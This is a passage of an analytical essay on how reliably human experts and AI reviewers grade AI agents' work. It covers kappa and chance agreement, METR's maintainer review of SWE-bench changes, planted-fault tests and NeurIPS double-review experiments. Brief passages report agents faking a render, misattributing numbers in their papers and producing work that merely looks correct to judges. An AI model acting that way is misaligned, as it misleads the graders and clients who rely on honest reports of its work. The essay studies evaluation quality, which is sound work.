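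The chance agreement of 33 percent assumes that graders use the three answers equally often, which gives a kappa of 0.35. If 60 percent of the answers were ties, chance agreement would be 44 percent and kappa would be 0.23. Both kappas are within the range for the accept-or-reject judgments, so the comparisons may be about as reliable, even though their raw agreement is 37 percentage points lower.

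### What happens to agreement as agents improve

Agents have improved since Mazeika and colleagues predicted that graders would come to agree less. The best score rose to 4.17 percent with Claude Opus 4.6 and then to 15.8 percent with Fable 5, which led the leaderboard in July 2026. Scale Labs still listed grader agreement as 94.4 percent at that point, and the Center for AI Safety published the new scores without a new agreement figure. The only published figure therefore dates from when graders were rejecting nearly all of the agents' work.

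Raw agreement should have fallen even if graders are exactly as consistent as before, because they would now agree less often by chance. On the pairwise reading, kappa was between 0.14 and 0.36. If graders now accept 15.8 percent of Fable 5's work, chance agreement is 73 percent, and the same kappa gives an observed agreement of 77 to 83 percent. If observed agreement were still 94.4 percent, kappa would be about 0.79, which would be strong evidence that graders share a standard. A new agreement figure would be much more informative than the old one, whether it was high or low.

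Graders may also have become less consistent, because the faults are harder to find. The Center now runs each agent with a second one that acts as a critic. The critic opens the files, takes screenshots and compares the work with the brief, and the first agent revises until the critic approves the work or the budget runs out. This should remove many of the faults that a human grader would have noticed in the first few minutes. Auditing acceptances also takes more work when scores are higher. On 240 projects, a score of 2.5 percent means six deliverables to check, and 15.8 percent means 38.

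### GDPval's blind comparisons

GDPval graders spent much longer on each task. An expert's first grading of a task took 109 minutes on average, about 27 percent of the 404 minutes a professional takes to do the task. Patwardhan and colleagues recruited experts from the relevant occupation, showed them the request and its reference files, and asked them to rank unlabeled deliverables, one of which came from a human professional. For each of 220 tasks, the team collected three deliverables from each AI model and had three experts grade each deliverable.

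The blinding was imperfect. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. Experts who recognized a model could have let its reputation influence their grades, which would raise their agreement if they shared the same opinion of it.

Agreement averaged 70.8 percent, on a measure that Patwardhan and colleagues defined themselves. A grade is 1 if the expert prefers the model's deliverable, 0 if the expert prefers the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two experts is 1 minus the difference between their grades, so a tie and a win count as half agreement. If *w*, *t* and *l* are the shares of wins, ties and losses for the model, two experts who answered at random with these frequencies would score

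chance agreement = 1 − t(1 − t) − 2wl

The paper lists win rates of 39.0 percent for GPT-5 and 29.1 percent for the smaller o4-mini. If another 10 percent of grades were ties, chance agreement would be 51 percent for GPT-5 and 56 percent for o4-mini. At those levels, the observed agreement of 70.8 percent corresponds to a chance-corrected agreement of 0.34 to 0.40. Krippendorff's alpha works with ordered scales, although Patwardhan and colleagues consider both it and kappa less directly applicable because their grades are ordered.

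Experts agreed more about weaker models. The paper's explanation is that these models' deliverables are easier to tell from a professional's and less likely to be preferred. Chance agreement also accounts for some of the difference. GPT-4o won only 12.5 percent of its comparisons, and with the same 10 percent of ties, experts grading at random in those proportions would agree 72 percent of the time. Higher agreement on GPT-4o therefore doesn't show that experts judge weak work more accurately. As models approach the professionals' level, raw agreement will tend to fall for the same reason as on the Remote Labor Index.

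Differences in what experts value may explain more of the disagreement than unclear briefs do. The graders considered 89 percent of the tasks well specified, so unclear briefs can't explain most of it. Claude Opus 4.1 was strongest on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was strongest on accuracy. An expert who cares most about layout and one who cares most about correct calculations could rank the two models differently even if both read the files correctly.

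Patwardhan and colleagues also had a second group of experts rate GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to the professional's. The second expert thought GPT-5's version was better in about 23 percent of the ratings, acceptable but weaker in roughly 48 percent, and bad or catastrophic in 29 percent. The losing work was therefore considered at least usable in about seven ratings out of ten, so losing a comparison does not by itself show that the work was unacceptable.

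If GPT-5 lost 61 percent of its comparisons and regrading reversed 23 percent of those losses, its win rate would rise by 14 points, not 23. But rechecking only the losses can only raise the score, and regrading the wins would presumably reverse some of them too. At the same reversal rate, that would lower its win rate by 9 points.

### Specialists who barely agree

Agreement was much lower in three smaller projects. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) recruited ten AI safety researchers to grade 135 short research proposals by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers graded each proposal. The researchers saw three proposals for the same research question at a time and gave each an overall score from 1 (typical AI output) to 5 (the quality expected of a full-time researcher). They had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised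 their scores.

Before discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53 percent of the time, barely above the 50 percent expected by chance. When a researcher felt strongly confident in a judgment after discussion, the pair who had not taken part in that discussion agreed with it 68 percent of the time. Baig and colleagues note that this gain comes from discussion and confidence filtering together. Discussion alone didn't help, since agreement between pairs across all confidence levels was 49 percent afterwards. Among strongly confident judgments, agreement rose from 59 percent (76 comparisons) to 68 percent (65 comparisons), but with so few comparisons the difference could easily be chance.

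The team then built a benchmark of 92 pairs of proposals and estimated expert accuracy on it at 77 percent. The correct answer for each pair is the preference of one researcher who was strongly confident after discussion and whose scores for the two proposals differed by at least two points. To estimate how well other experts would do, the team randomly drew one score for each proposal from the two researchers in the other discussion pair and checked which proposal scored higher, leaving out ties. They could do this for 85 of the 92 pairs, and the higher-scoring proposal was the one the first researcher preferred 77 percent of the time.

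The two scores often came from different people, so a strict grader may have scored one proposal and a lenient grader the other. Baig and colleagues think this makes 77 percent a slight underestimate. When they used only pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83 percent, but there were just 50 such pairs. However, the selection of pairs pushes the figure up, because somebody found each pair easy to judge, and the team adopted the confidence and score-gap filters after seeing that they raised agreement in the same data. The 77 percent therefore applies to the clearest cases and is weak evidence of how reliably these researchers judge an ordinary pair.

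The 77 percent figure also measures agreement with only one person, who can be wrong. If both sides are equally accurate and make independent errors, 77 percent agreement means that each is right about 87 percent of the time. On the same assumptions, the original 53 percent agreement would mean that each is right about 62 percent of the time.

Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis*, found even less agreement on work closer to a long agent task. Six AI models had to plan how to use public gene-activity data to predict which lung cancer patients respond to immunotherapy. The plan had to cover every step from choosing datasets to validating the final model. Some outputs came from agents with access to a package of research instructions and tools published by AIPOCH, the company where the researchers work. Two experts graded all 21 outputs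 from 1 to 7 without knowing which system had produced each one.

For overall quality, the ICC of a single expert's grade was −0.15. A true ICC is a share of variance and can't be negative, but an estimate falls below zero when two grades of the same output differ more than grades of different outputs do. The experts' grades differed by 0.67 points on average, while outputs made with the package scored only 0.39 points higher than those made without it. Yao and colleagues therefore treat the improvement as a lead for further research.

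However, a difference of 0.67 on a seven-point scale is fairly small. The two groups of outputs averaged 5.11 and 5.50, so the experts seem to have found most of the work decent but disagreed about which of it was best. The same two experts might have agreed well on a set that included both terrible and excellent analyses, because an ICC depends on the range of work being graded, much as kappa on the Remote Labor Index depends on the acceptance rate. The sample also had only 21 outputs, so the true ICC could plausibly be as high as 0.3.

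*Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement separately for different aspects of coding work. The researchers rebuilt tasks from real requests to coding agents and had two software developers independently grade 56 of the resulting deliverables. The developers gave each deliverable a 0, 1 or 2 on each of 11 criteria, rather than one overall grade. The researchers rewrote the criteria and repeated the grading until they considered agreement high, but the weighted average kappa between the two developers was still only 0.34.

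The developers agreed most on what they could check by using the program. Kappa was 0.62 for whether the code ran and 0.53 for the interface, but 0.07 for robustness and zero for readability. The readability grades never differed from the final reference grade by more than one point, so the developers may have given almost everything the same grade. If the pattern holds for other work, graders who run the program or open the 3D model will be more consistent than those who read the code or look at a render.

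Shi and colleagues also report that the developers matched the reference 92.9 percent of the time on whether work was at least partly usable. This figure is not directly comparable with the kappa of 0.34 because it reduces three grades to two, does not correct for chance agreement, and compares the developers with a reference rather than with each other. A third developer set that reference after reading both developers' grades and reasons. The developers' average kappa with the reference was 0.54, higher than their kappa with each other, as one would expect when the reference draws on their own judgments.

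### Error or a difference of standards

More careful grading would not remove every disagreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to grade 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health. These were single replies, not agent tasks, but the study is unusually informative about why experts disagree because the researchers interviewed the psychiatrists afterwards.

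The psychiatrists had practiced together for 90 minutes, and each of the eight criteria had a five-point scale with written descriptions. Even so, the ICC for a single psychiatrist ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the criteria. They disagreed most about replies to people with hallucinations or suicidal thoughts, and least about replies concerning ADHD.

The lowest ICC was for whether a reply made its own limits clear. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, and said in the interview that a reply deserved a high grade only if it reminded the user that it came from an AI. Another thought a reply only had to avoid posing as therapy and suggest professional help. This second psychiatrist gave 170 replies a 4, and the first gave 163 of those a 2. Adjusting for strictness would not fix this, because the first psychiatrist's grades would still be nearly identical to one another.

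Jafari and colleagues describe three clinical outlooks behind the grades. One psychiatrist looked first for possible harm, one asked whether the reply would keep the person engaged and lead them to seek help, and one stressed the user's culture and circumstances. All three are legitimate positions within psychiatry, and the researchers argue that averaging the grades produces one that none of the experts would defend. With only one psychiatrist per outlook, though, the study can't separate the effect of an outlook from that of an individual. The interviews also came after the grading, so some of the explanations may be rationalizations.

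Evaluators can distinguish errors from differences of standards by asking what would change a grader's mind. In the TASTE discussions, some researchers had simply misread a proposal, and pointing to the passage could resolve the disagreement. Someone who accepted the bathroom redesign because of its faked render would probably reverse the verdict after opening the 3D model. The two psychiatrists could both see that a reply contained no reminder about AI, but they disagreed about whether it needed one. An evaluator could therefore show each grader the facts the other had relied on, without the other's verdict, and count the disagreements that remain. Checking graders for consistency is a weaker test, because a grader who never opens the 3D file can make the same error every time.

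How to handle the remaining disagreements depends on what the score is for. The Remote Labor Index is based on what a reasonable client would accept, but reasonable clients have different standards. Suppose 30 percent of reasonable clients would accept each deliverable, and graders are a random sample of reasonable clients. On average, 30 percent of the votes would be to accept, which correctly predicts how often a random client would be satisfied. A majority vote of three graders would accept only about 22 percent of the deliverables. Majority voting helps when graders are trying to find the same right answer, but here it understates how often clients would be satisfied. Publishing the individual votes would let readers calculate both figures.

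An evaluator can also choose a standard in advance. A rule that every mental health reply must identify itself as coming from an AI would probably have brought the psychiatrists' grades much closer together, but it would also have imposed one psychiatrist's view on the other two. For agent tasks, the client can often set the standard. The client who commissioned the ring, for example, can say whether crude prongs matter. It is still unknown how much of the disagreement about agent work comes from differing standards. A floor plan or a financial model contains many more facts to check than a supportive message does, so grading errors may play a larger part.

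### Shared mistakes and the effect of task length

Trace2Eval contains a possible example of graders who agree with each other more than with the right answer. One criterion, graded on a two-point scale, was whether the agent had added useful features beyond the request. The two developers' grades averaged 0.70 points below the reference. Their kappa was 0.29 with each other but 0.12 with the reference, although in that study they usually agreed more with the reference than with each other. Either they shared a stricter idea of what counts as a useful feature, or the third developer was too generous. Agreement statistics can't distinguish these explanations, because all the evidence consists of people's grades of the same work.

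We also can't tell from these studies whether longer tasks are harder to grade, because the studies differ in too many other ways, as the table shows. A dash means there is no figure for grading time.

| Study | Work graded | People grading each work | Scale | Average or allotted time | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Freelance projects averaging 28.9 hours | 2 or 3 | 3 grades, reduced to accept or reject | 11.4 minutes | 94.4%, formula unknown |
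| Patwardhan and colleagues | Professional tasks averaging about 7 hours | 3 | Win, tie or loss against a professional | 109 minutes | 70.8%, with half credit for a tie against a win or loss |
| Baig and colleagues | Short research proposals | 4 | 1 to 5 | 6 minutes | 53% before discussion |
| Yao and colleagues | Plans for a biomedical analysis | 2 experts | 1 to 7 | – | ICC −0.15 |
| Shi and colleagues | Coding deliverables | 2 | 0 to 2 on 11 criteria | – | Average kappa 0.34 |
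| Jafari and colleagues | Single chatbot replies | 3 | 1 to 5 on 8 criteria | – | ICC 0.09 to 0.30 |

The longest projects have the highest raw agreement and some of the shortest works have the lowest. Most of the long projects were obvious failures, so this pattern doesn't show that length makes grading easier. Agreement on the same task can also vary with the model being graded. In the mental health study, the psychiatrists' grades for making limits clear differed more on GPT-5's replies than on any other model's.

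Both large benchmarks recorded how long each task took a professional, so their teams could calculate agreement separately for short and long tasks. Raw agreement percentages would still be misleading, because the agreement expected by chance changes with the win rate. On GDPval, models won less often on longer tasks. If the win rate fell from 40 to 20 percent, with 10 percent ties throughout, chance agreement would rise from 51 to 63 percent, and experts could appear to agree more on long tasks even if they graded them less consistently. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that success did not fall as projects got longer, so this distortion is less likely there.

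Correcting for chance doesn't remove the differences in kind between long and short tasks. Grading an animated advertisement takes different skills from grading a logo, regardless of length. A cleaner experiment would have the same experts grade both whole large projects and single stages of those projects, with deliverables chosen so that about half were acceptable at each length. The experts would need grading time in proportion to the work, or the experiment would partly measure how rushed they were.

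## Grading work whose quality is already known

When two graders disagree, their grades don't show which of them is wrong. An evaluator can measure how often graders are wrong by mixing in some work with a known outcome and hiding where it came from. The share of good items that graders reject gives the false rejection rate, and the share of bad items they accept gives the false acceptance rate. Both rates are used in the correction formula.

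The design depends on graders not recognizing the test items, because people who suspect a test may check more carefully than usual. Someone must also know the quality of those items independently of the graders. Software projects are a convenient source of such items, since they keep a public record of which changes they merged.

### Human code changes that maintainers rejected

METR (2026) used this record to check the grading of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects. An agent writes a fix for each issue, and a program tests it. METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 changes by five AI models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. The maintainers worked in GitHub, as they normally do, and knew only that some of the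 changes came from people. They either accepted each change or requested revisions, and rated its progress toward being mergeable from 0 to 100 percent.

The graders accepted only 32 of the 47 human changes (68 percent), but their progress ratings for the 47 averaged about 90 percent. Forty of the changes (about 85 percent) received a rating of at least 80 percent, so at least eight of the 15 rejected changes must have been rated that highly.

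This suggests that the maintainers mostly agreed with the original decisions about how good the work was, but disagreed about whether the remaining faults mattered. A yes-or-no verdict magnifies such small differences. Suppose two maintainers both accept any change they consider at least 90 percent finished. If they rate a change at 88 and 92 percent, they give opposite verdicts, but if they rate it at 28 and 32 percent, they both reject it. Accept-or-reject verdicts should therefore be least reliable for work that is almost good enough.

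The 15 rejections are not necessarily mistakes, because the decision to merge was also someone's judgment. Suppose half of all submitted changes would satisfy 90 percent of maintainers and the other half would satisfy 30 percent. If one maintainer decides what to merge and another reviews the merged changes later, the second will accept only 75 percent of them, even though standards haven't changed, because some of the changes had a lenient first reviewer.

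### The gap between tests and maintainers

METR mainly wanted to measure how much the benchmark's tests overstate what agents can do. It assumed that maintainers would reject every AI change that failed the tests. Averaged over the five models, the test pass rate was 35 percentage points higher than the maintainers' acceptance rate. Some of this gap comes from the maintainers' strictness, since all the human changes pass the tests. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that 34 percent becomes 50 percent. This reduced the average gap to 24 points. The two gaps imply that the agents passed the tests on about 58 percent of issues and that maintainers accepted about 23 percent, or 33.5 percent after the adjustment.

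Near misses account for part of the gap. When METR counted a change as successful if its progress rating was above 80 percent, the unadjusted gap shrank by 11 points, or about a third. The rest came from changes that passed the tests but that maintainers thought needed more work.

The gap also varied between projects. After the adjustment, METR found a gap of 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, so the data can't show whether pytest has stricter standards or just had a stricter maintainer in this study.

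The evidence that the gap is widening is weaker. The adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test pass rate, with a standard error of 5.5, which is not significant at the 5 percent level. Among models that led the field when they came out, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and for scikit-learn it was in the opposite direction. The unadjusted difference of 15.5 points a year seems like stronger evidence, but false rejections could explain more than half of it. METR's figures imply that the test pass rate rose by about 28 points a year. If the share of acceptable work had risen just as fast, and maintainers rejected 32 percent of good work, their acceptance rate would have risen by only 19 points a year.

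### METR's earlier review

In August 2025, METR staff reviewed 15 changes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote for two open-source projects and found none of them mergeable, including the four that passed the projects' tests. The agent passed those tests in 38 percent of its attempts at 18 tasks. METR estimated that the 15 changes would take an average of 42 minutes each to fix, but described these estimates as very rough. The original developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours to complete the tasks.

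This review had no human baseline, so it doesn't show how many merged human changes the same staff would have rejected. Zero acceptances out of 15 is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to 18 percent. If the staff were as strict as the maintainers in the later study, up to 27 percent of the agent's work could have been acceptable.

The March 2026 study improved on the earlier review. Maintainers reviewed the changes without being told who had written each one, and METR could gauge their strictness from how they judged the human-written ones. The study also covered 95 tasks instead of 18, and five models instead of one. However, the tasks were much smaller, with human solutions averaging about 17 changed lines, compared with more than 500 in the earlier review. METR also asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which its staff had counted as a failure in the earlier review.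 Counting missing tests doesn't alone explain the earlier result, because every one of the 15 changes had at least three of the five faults on METR's checklist.

### Testing the correction

Dividing by 68 percent recovers the true rate only if graders never accept bad work and reject good AI work exactly as often as good human work. In the notation of the earlier formulas, the division leaves

adjusted rate = p + (1 − p)f / (1 − r)

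Any false acceptances therefore stay in the score, and the adjustment multiplies their effect by about 1.5. The table shows how the five models' average result changes under different assumptions, with METR's own adjustment in the first row.

| Good human changes accepted | Good AI changes accepted | Bad AI changes accepted, if they pass the tests | Truly acceptable AI work | Gap to the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
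| 68% | 68% | 0% | 33.5% | 24.2 points |
| 55% | 55% | 0% | 41.5% | 16.2 points |
| 81% | 81% | 0% | 28.2% | 29.5 points |
| 68% | 60% | 0% | 38.1% | 19.7 points |
| 68% | 68% | 10% | 29.4% | 28.4 points |

The second and third rows reflect the small number of human changes, which was 47. The standard error of the baseline is √(0.68 × 0.32 / 47), or 6.8 points, and the 95 percent interval runs from about 55 to 81 percent. METR treated the 68 percent as exact when calculating its published intervals. Including its uncertainty raises the standard error of the 24-point gap from 2.7 to about 4.3 points, which gives an interval of roughly 16 to 33 points. The gap is still clear, but its size is much less certain than METR reported. Estimating the baseline to within 5 points would take more than 300 human changes.

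The fourth row allows for maintainers being stricter with AI work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers how willing they would be to accept, without further explanation, a change that had passed its automatic checks. For every type of change, more reviewers rated the AI-written version lower than rated it higher. The difference was largest for refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does), where 146 rated the AI version lower and 21 rated it higher. These are survey answers, not actual rejections. METR did not tell its maintainers which changes came from AI, but it acknowledges that they could have guessed from the style.

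Maintainers may also have recognized some of the human changes, since their own projects had merged them. If this made them more lenient, the true baseline is below 68 percent. Both kinds of recognition would make the agents' adjusted scores too low.

Shifts in project standards could push the scores the other way. METR put each change into a copy of the project as it stood when the issue was open, which may have been years ago. A human change follows the conventions of that time, while a recent AI model may follow newer ones. Maintainers who apply today's standards would then reject human work more often than equally good AI work, and the adjustment would overstate the agents' performance.

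The maintainers also couldn't run the automatic tests and style checks that every change normally goes through, though METR told them that the changes had passed a set of tests. This may have made some maintainers more cautious and others more trusting. These effects would largely cancel out if they were the same for human and AI changes.

There is little evidence about the last row of the table. METR's procedure rules out false acceptances of work that fails the tests, so only bad changes that pass them can inflate the score. Maintainers reviewed 31 AI changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. For one issue, METR concluded that the tests had rejected valid work, but a maintainer could instead have accepted bad work. One in 27 is a low rate, although with so few issues the true rate could be as high as 19 percent. METR didn't select these changes at random, and work that fails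 the tests is presumably easier to reject than work that passes.

### From short fixes to long tasks

The 68 percent acceptance rate for 17-line fixes may not hold for work that takes days, because longer work gives graders more to object to. If maintainers judged each 17-line block independently and rejected a change after any objection, a 170-line change would pass only 0.68¹⁰ of the time, or about 2 percent. Projects regularly merge changes of that size, so maintainers must be more forgiving of individual faults in larger work. We don't know how much more forgiving they are, so 68 percent could be too high or too low for long tasks.

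Running METR's check on other professional work would take some planning. On the Remote Labor Index, graders already see the professional's version as a reference, so an evaluator could not also use it as a hidden test item. A second professional would have to do the same project, and the original client would have to confirm that the result was acceptable. If each project took 29 hours, 47 such items would require more than 1,300 hours of paid work.

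### When the reference is wrong

Items of known quality are only useful if the quality assigned to them is correct. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, gave AI agents 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. They compared each numerical answer with a solution from the physicist who contributed the problem. At first they marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong. When they consulted the contributors, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and in each of these cases Astra's answer was correct. Its final score was 49 out of 50.

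Errors like these matter more as agents improve, because a larger share of the answers marked wrong are right. Suppose the reference answers are wrong on 6 percent of tasks, the agent's errors are independent of the reference's, and the two never make the same mistake. An agent that is wrong on 40 percent of tasks will be right in only about 8 percent of its disagreements with the reference. An agent that is wrong on 2 percent will be right in about 75 percent of them. METR similarly points out that if 2 percent of the tasks are broken, even a perfect agent may never score above 98 percent.

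A wrong reference also distorts graders' measured error rates. A grader who correctly accepts the agent's work will appear to have made a false acceptance, while one who repeats the reference's mistake will appear reliable. Once agents match or exceed the experts who write the references, an evaluator who selects graders by these error rates could keep the worse ones.

Rechecking only the answers that differ from the reference can only raise the agent's score, because nobody looks for cases where the agent and the reference made the same mistake. This applies to rechecking GPT-5's losses on GDPval. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) avoided this problem in a test of AI code reviewers by rechecking all 90 of its labels. The recheck changed eight labels from wrong to correct and three from correct to wrong.

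Coding benchmarks have the same problem on a larger scale. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, are broken. Some tests reject correct work because they require details that the instructions never mention, and others check too little and pass incomplete work. Epoch AI had estimated that 5 to 10 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were flawed, but OpenAI now considers that benchmark fundamentally flawed as well. METR counted every AI change that SWE-bench Verified's tests rejected as a failure, so its maintainer scores are too low if some of those changes were good.

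Evaluators can't settle a dispute about the overall quality of a ring design or a research plan by redoing a calculation, as physicists can with a disputed answer. They can instead have someone check the parts that have a definite answer, such as whether a payment schedule adds up, or find out later whether the client used the work.

### Planted faults

METR's human changes measure false rejections. Measuring false acceptances would require deliverables that look good but aren't. An evaluator could copy a deliverable that qualified graders accept and add one fault serious enough that a client who knew about it would refuse the work. Other experts, told about the fault, would confirm that it is that serious. Separate groups of graders would then judge the original and the copy without knowing that either was a test. In the ring project, for example, the copy could have the wrong band size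 in the 3D model but unchanged renders.

The result would depend heavily on the size and type of the faults the evaluator chose. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI grader's ratings of teaching videos and asked experts to check the ratings. The experts caught 29 percent of the ratings that were off by two points and 55 percent of those off by four. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system found 71 errors, and the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information from a paper.

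Planted faults should therefore resemble the faults agents actually make. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined numbers in research papers written by AI agents. Roughly four in five of the unsupported numbers were real results that the agent had attached to the wrong experiment, metric or run. An evaluator could imitate this by swapping in a figure from another run instead of making one up. The test might still be too easy. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that training on human feedback pushes AI systems to produce work that looks correct to human judges. If so, an agent's own mistakes may be harder to spot than planted ones, and graders would accept more bad work in practice than they do in the test.

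Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment with human experts in *DiscoveryAgent*. They took a paper that an AI system had written about its own research, inserted 36 errors that misrepresented the results, and gave eight machine-learning researchers an hour each to review it. They had already removed errors that seemed too easy or almost impossible to find. Four reviewers had the paper and code but no AI tools. Together they reported 21 problems, only one of which matched an inserted error. The other four also had the system's full research records and an AI assistant for searching them, and found an average of 3.5 inserted errors each.

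On average, reviewers found about 0.7 percent of the errors without the assistant and about 10 percent with it. If those rates applied to a deliverable with five serious faults, all equally hard to find, a reviewer would notice at least one about 3 percent of the time without the assistant and 40 percent of the time with it. Real graders might do better, since these reviewers had to divide one hour among 36 errors. The experiment had only eight participants, and they were not asked for an overall verdict. The reviewers without the assistant reported 20 other problems, some of which may have been real, so they might have rejected the paper anyway.

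Shen and colleagues measured accept-or-reject verdicts on agent work, but the graders were AI models. All 90 code changes had passed a benchmark's original tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests and the researchers' own checks. Agents had made these mistakes naturally. Depending on the model and how much effort it used, the AI reviewers accepted between 45 and 78 percent of the wrong changes and rejected between 6 and 20 percent of the correct ones. However, for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original issue may not have required what the stricter test checks, so some of the false acceptances may have been reasonable. Two of the three researchers work for a company whose product uses AI code review.

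No published study appears to have asked experts for accept-or-reject verdicts on long agent deliverables with planted faults. Such a study would have to be large to be useful for benchmarks with low scores. If graders accepted three out of 100 faulty deliverables, the 95 percent interval for the false acceptance rate would run from about 1 to 8.5 percent. For an agent that truly succeeds on 5 percent of tasks, the expected score would be about 7 points higher at the top of that range than at the bottom.

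## What happens when papers and grants are reviewed twice

Peer review closely resembles the grading of long agent tasks. Reviewers of papers and grant applications give an overall verdict on long, complex work that has no answer key, and the Remote Labor Index borrowed its grading method from peer review. Peer review also has far more repeated gradings than agent evaluation. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has run two experiments in which separate committees put the same papers through the full review process.

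### Two committees for the same paper

In 2014 and 2021, the conference's program chairs chose about 10 percent of submissions at random and sent each one to two committees. Each committee had its own reviewers, usually three or four, and its own area chair, who led the discussion and recommended a decision. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment as program chairs and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues describe the second in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). In the second experiment, the committees didn't know that another committee was reviewing the same papers.

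| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the experiment | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by both committees | 22 | 99 |
| Accepted by only one | 43 | 203 |
| Accepted by neither | 101 | 580 |
| Share of decisions that differ | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Share expected from random decisions | 38.7% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee did not accept | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| Kappa | 0.33 | 0.34 |

The committees did only somewhat better than chance. In 2021, their decisions differed on 23.0 percent of papers, while random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have differed on 35.1 percent.

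The 23 percent and the 50.6 percent describe the same 203 papers. Dividing 203 by all 882 papers gives 23 percent. The two committees made 401 acceptances between them, and dividing 203 by 401 gives 50.6 percent. The first figure is lower because it includes the 580 papers that neither committee accepted. In general,

share of acceptances reversed = share of decisions that differ / (2 × acceptance rate)

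On a benchmark that agents mostly fail, the gap between the two figures can be much larger. The Remote Labor Index reports 94.4 percent agreement, which may mean that pairs of graders gave the same verdict that often. If so, and if graders accept 5 percent of the work, a second grader would reverse 56 percent of the first one's acceptances. If they accept 3 percent, the second grader would reverse 93 percent. The team's audit of every acceptance was therefore an important safeguard.

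The same effect appears in how NeurIPS committees picked papers for talks. One committee picked 29 and the other 25, with three in common. If the conference had accepted only those papers, the committees would have agreed on 94.6 percent of all papers, almost exactly the Remote Labor Index's figure, but kappa would have been only 0.08. Picking talks may be unusually subjective, since it depends partly on how many people a paper will interest. Accepting more papers wouldn't have made the committees much more consistent, though. When Beygelzimer and colleagues also counted as accepted the rejected papers that area chairs had marked as possible acceptances, the improvement over chance stayed at 35 percent.

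The 2021 data include 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing their reviews. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) leaves these out because no committee decided on them, which raises the share of differing decisions to 26.6 percent and lowers kappa to about 0.31. Some authors also put more effort into answering the more favorable reviews, and for 50 papers they replied only to the committee with the higher scores. Just two of those 50 papers were accepted, so this can't explain many of the 203 differing decisions.

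### Individual reviewers

The NeurIPS figures are for committees that discussed each paper and read the authors' replies. Individual reviewers agree with each other less. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts and found a mean ICC of 0.34 and a mean kappa of 0.17.

Larger studies found lower agreement, with an expected ICC of 0.40 for a study of 100 manuscripts and 0.34 for one of 500. Bornmann and colleagues think this is publication bias, because a small study may get published only if it finds high agreement. Agreement was also lower in studies that described their rating scale, which the researchers treat as a sign of better quality. However, only four of the 44 results in this analysis came from studies that didn't describe their scale. Reported agreement on agent benchmarks could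 be inflated in a similar way if developers who find low agreement revise their instructions or leave the figure out.

Neither academic discipline nor hiding the authors' names made a detectable difference to how well reviewers agreed, though only three results came from studies that hid the names. Reviewers agreed about as well on full papers as on short abstracts. This suggests that longer work isn't inherently harder to grade consistently, but the evidence is weak because an abstract also gives a reviewer less to go on.

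Recent data look much the same. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analyzed reviews from four Norwegian research funders and found ICCs of 0.18 to 0.29 for a single review. They estimate that it would take the average score of 8 to 14 reviewers to reach 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) used reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. When one set of scores favored one of two papers, a second set favored the same paper 61.0 percent of the time. Different people scored the two papers, as in the TASTE study of research proposals, so differences in how harshly they score probably lower this figure.

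Nobody has repeated the NeurIPS experiment since 2021, but Huang used public review scores to simulate it for ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, from 2017 to 2025. A second committee would have changed an estimated 20 to 25 percent of decisions. This share showed no clear trend, even though submissions grew about 24-fold. When Huang tested the method against the 2021 experiment, it predicted 21.9 percent disagreement with four reviewers per committee. The actual figure was 26.6 percent, so the ICLR estimates may be too low.

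### When all the work is good

Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) reported the most pessimistic result in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*. They recreated the review process of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, with 25 real applications. The estimated reliability of a single reviewer's rating was zero, with a 95 percent interval from 0 to 0.14. Discussion within panels didn't bring different panels into agreement. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017), a set of slides from the same project, reported an alpha of 0.67 within panels after discussion but −0.05 between panels.

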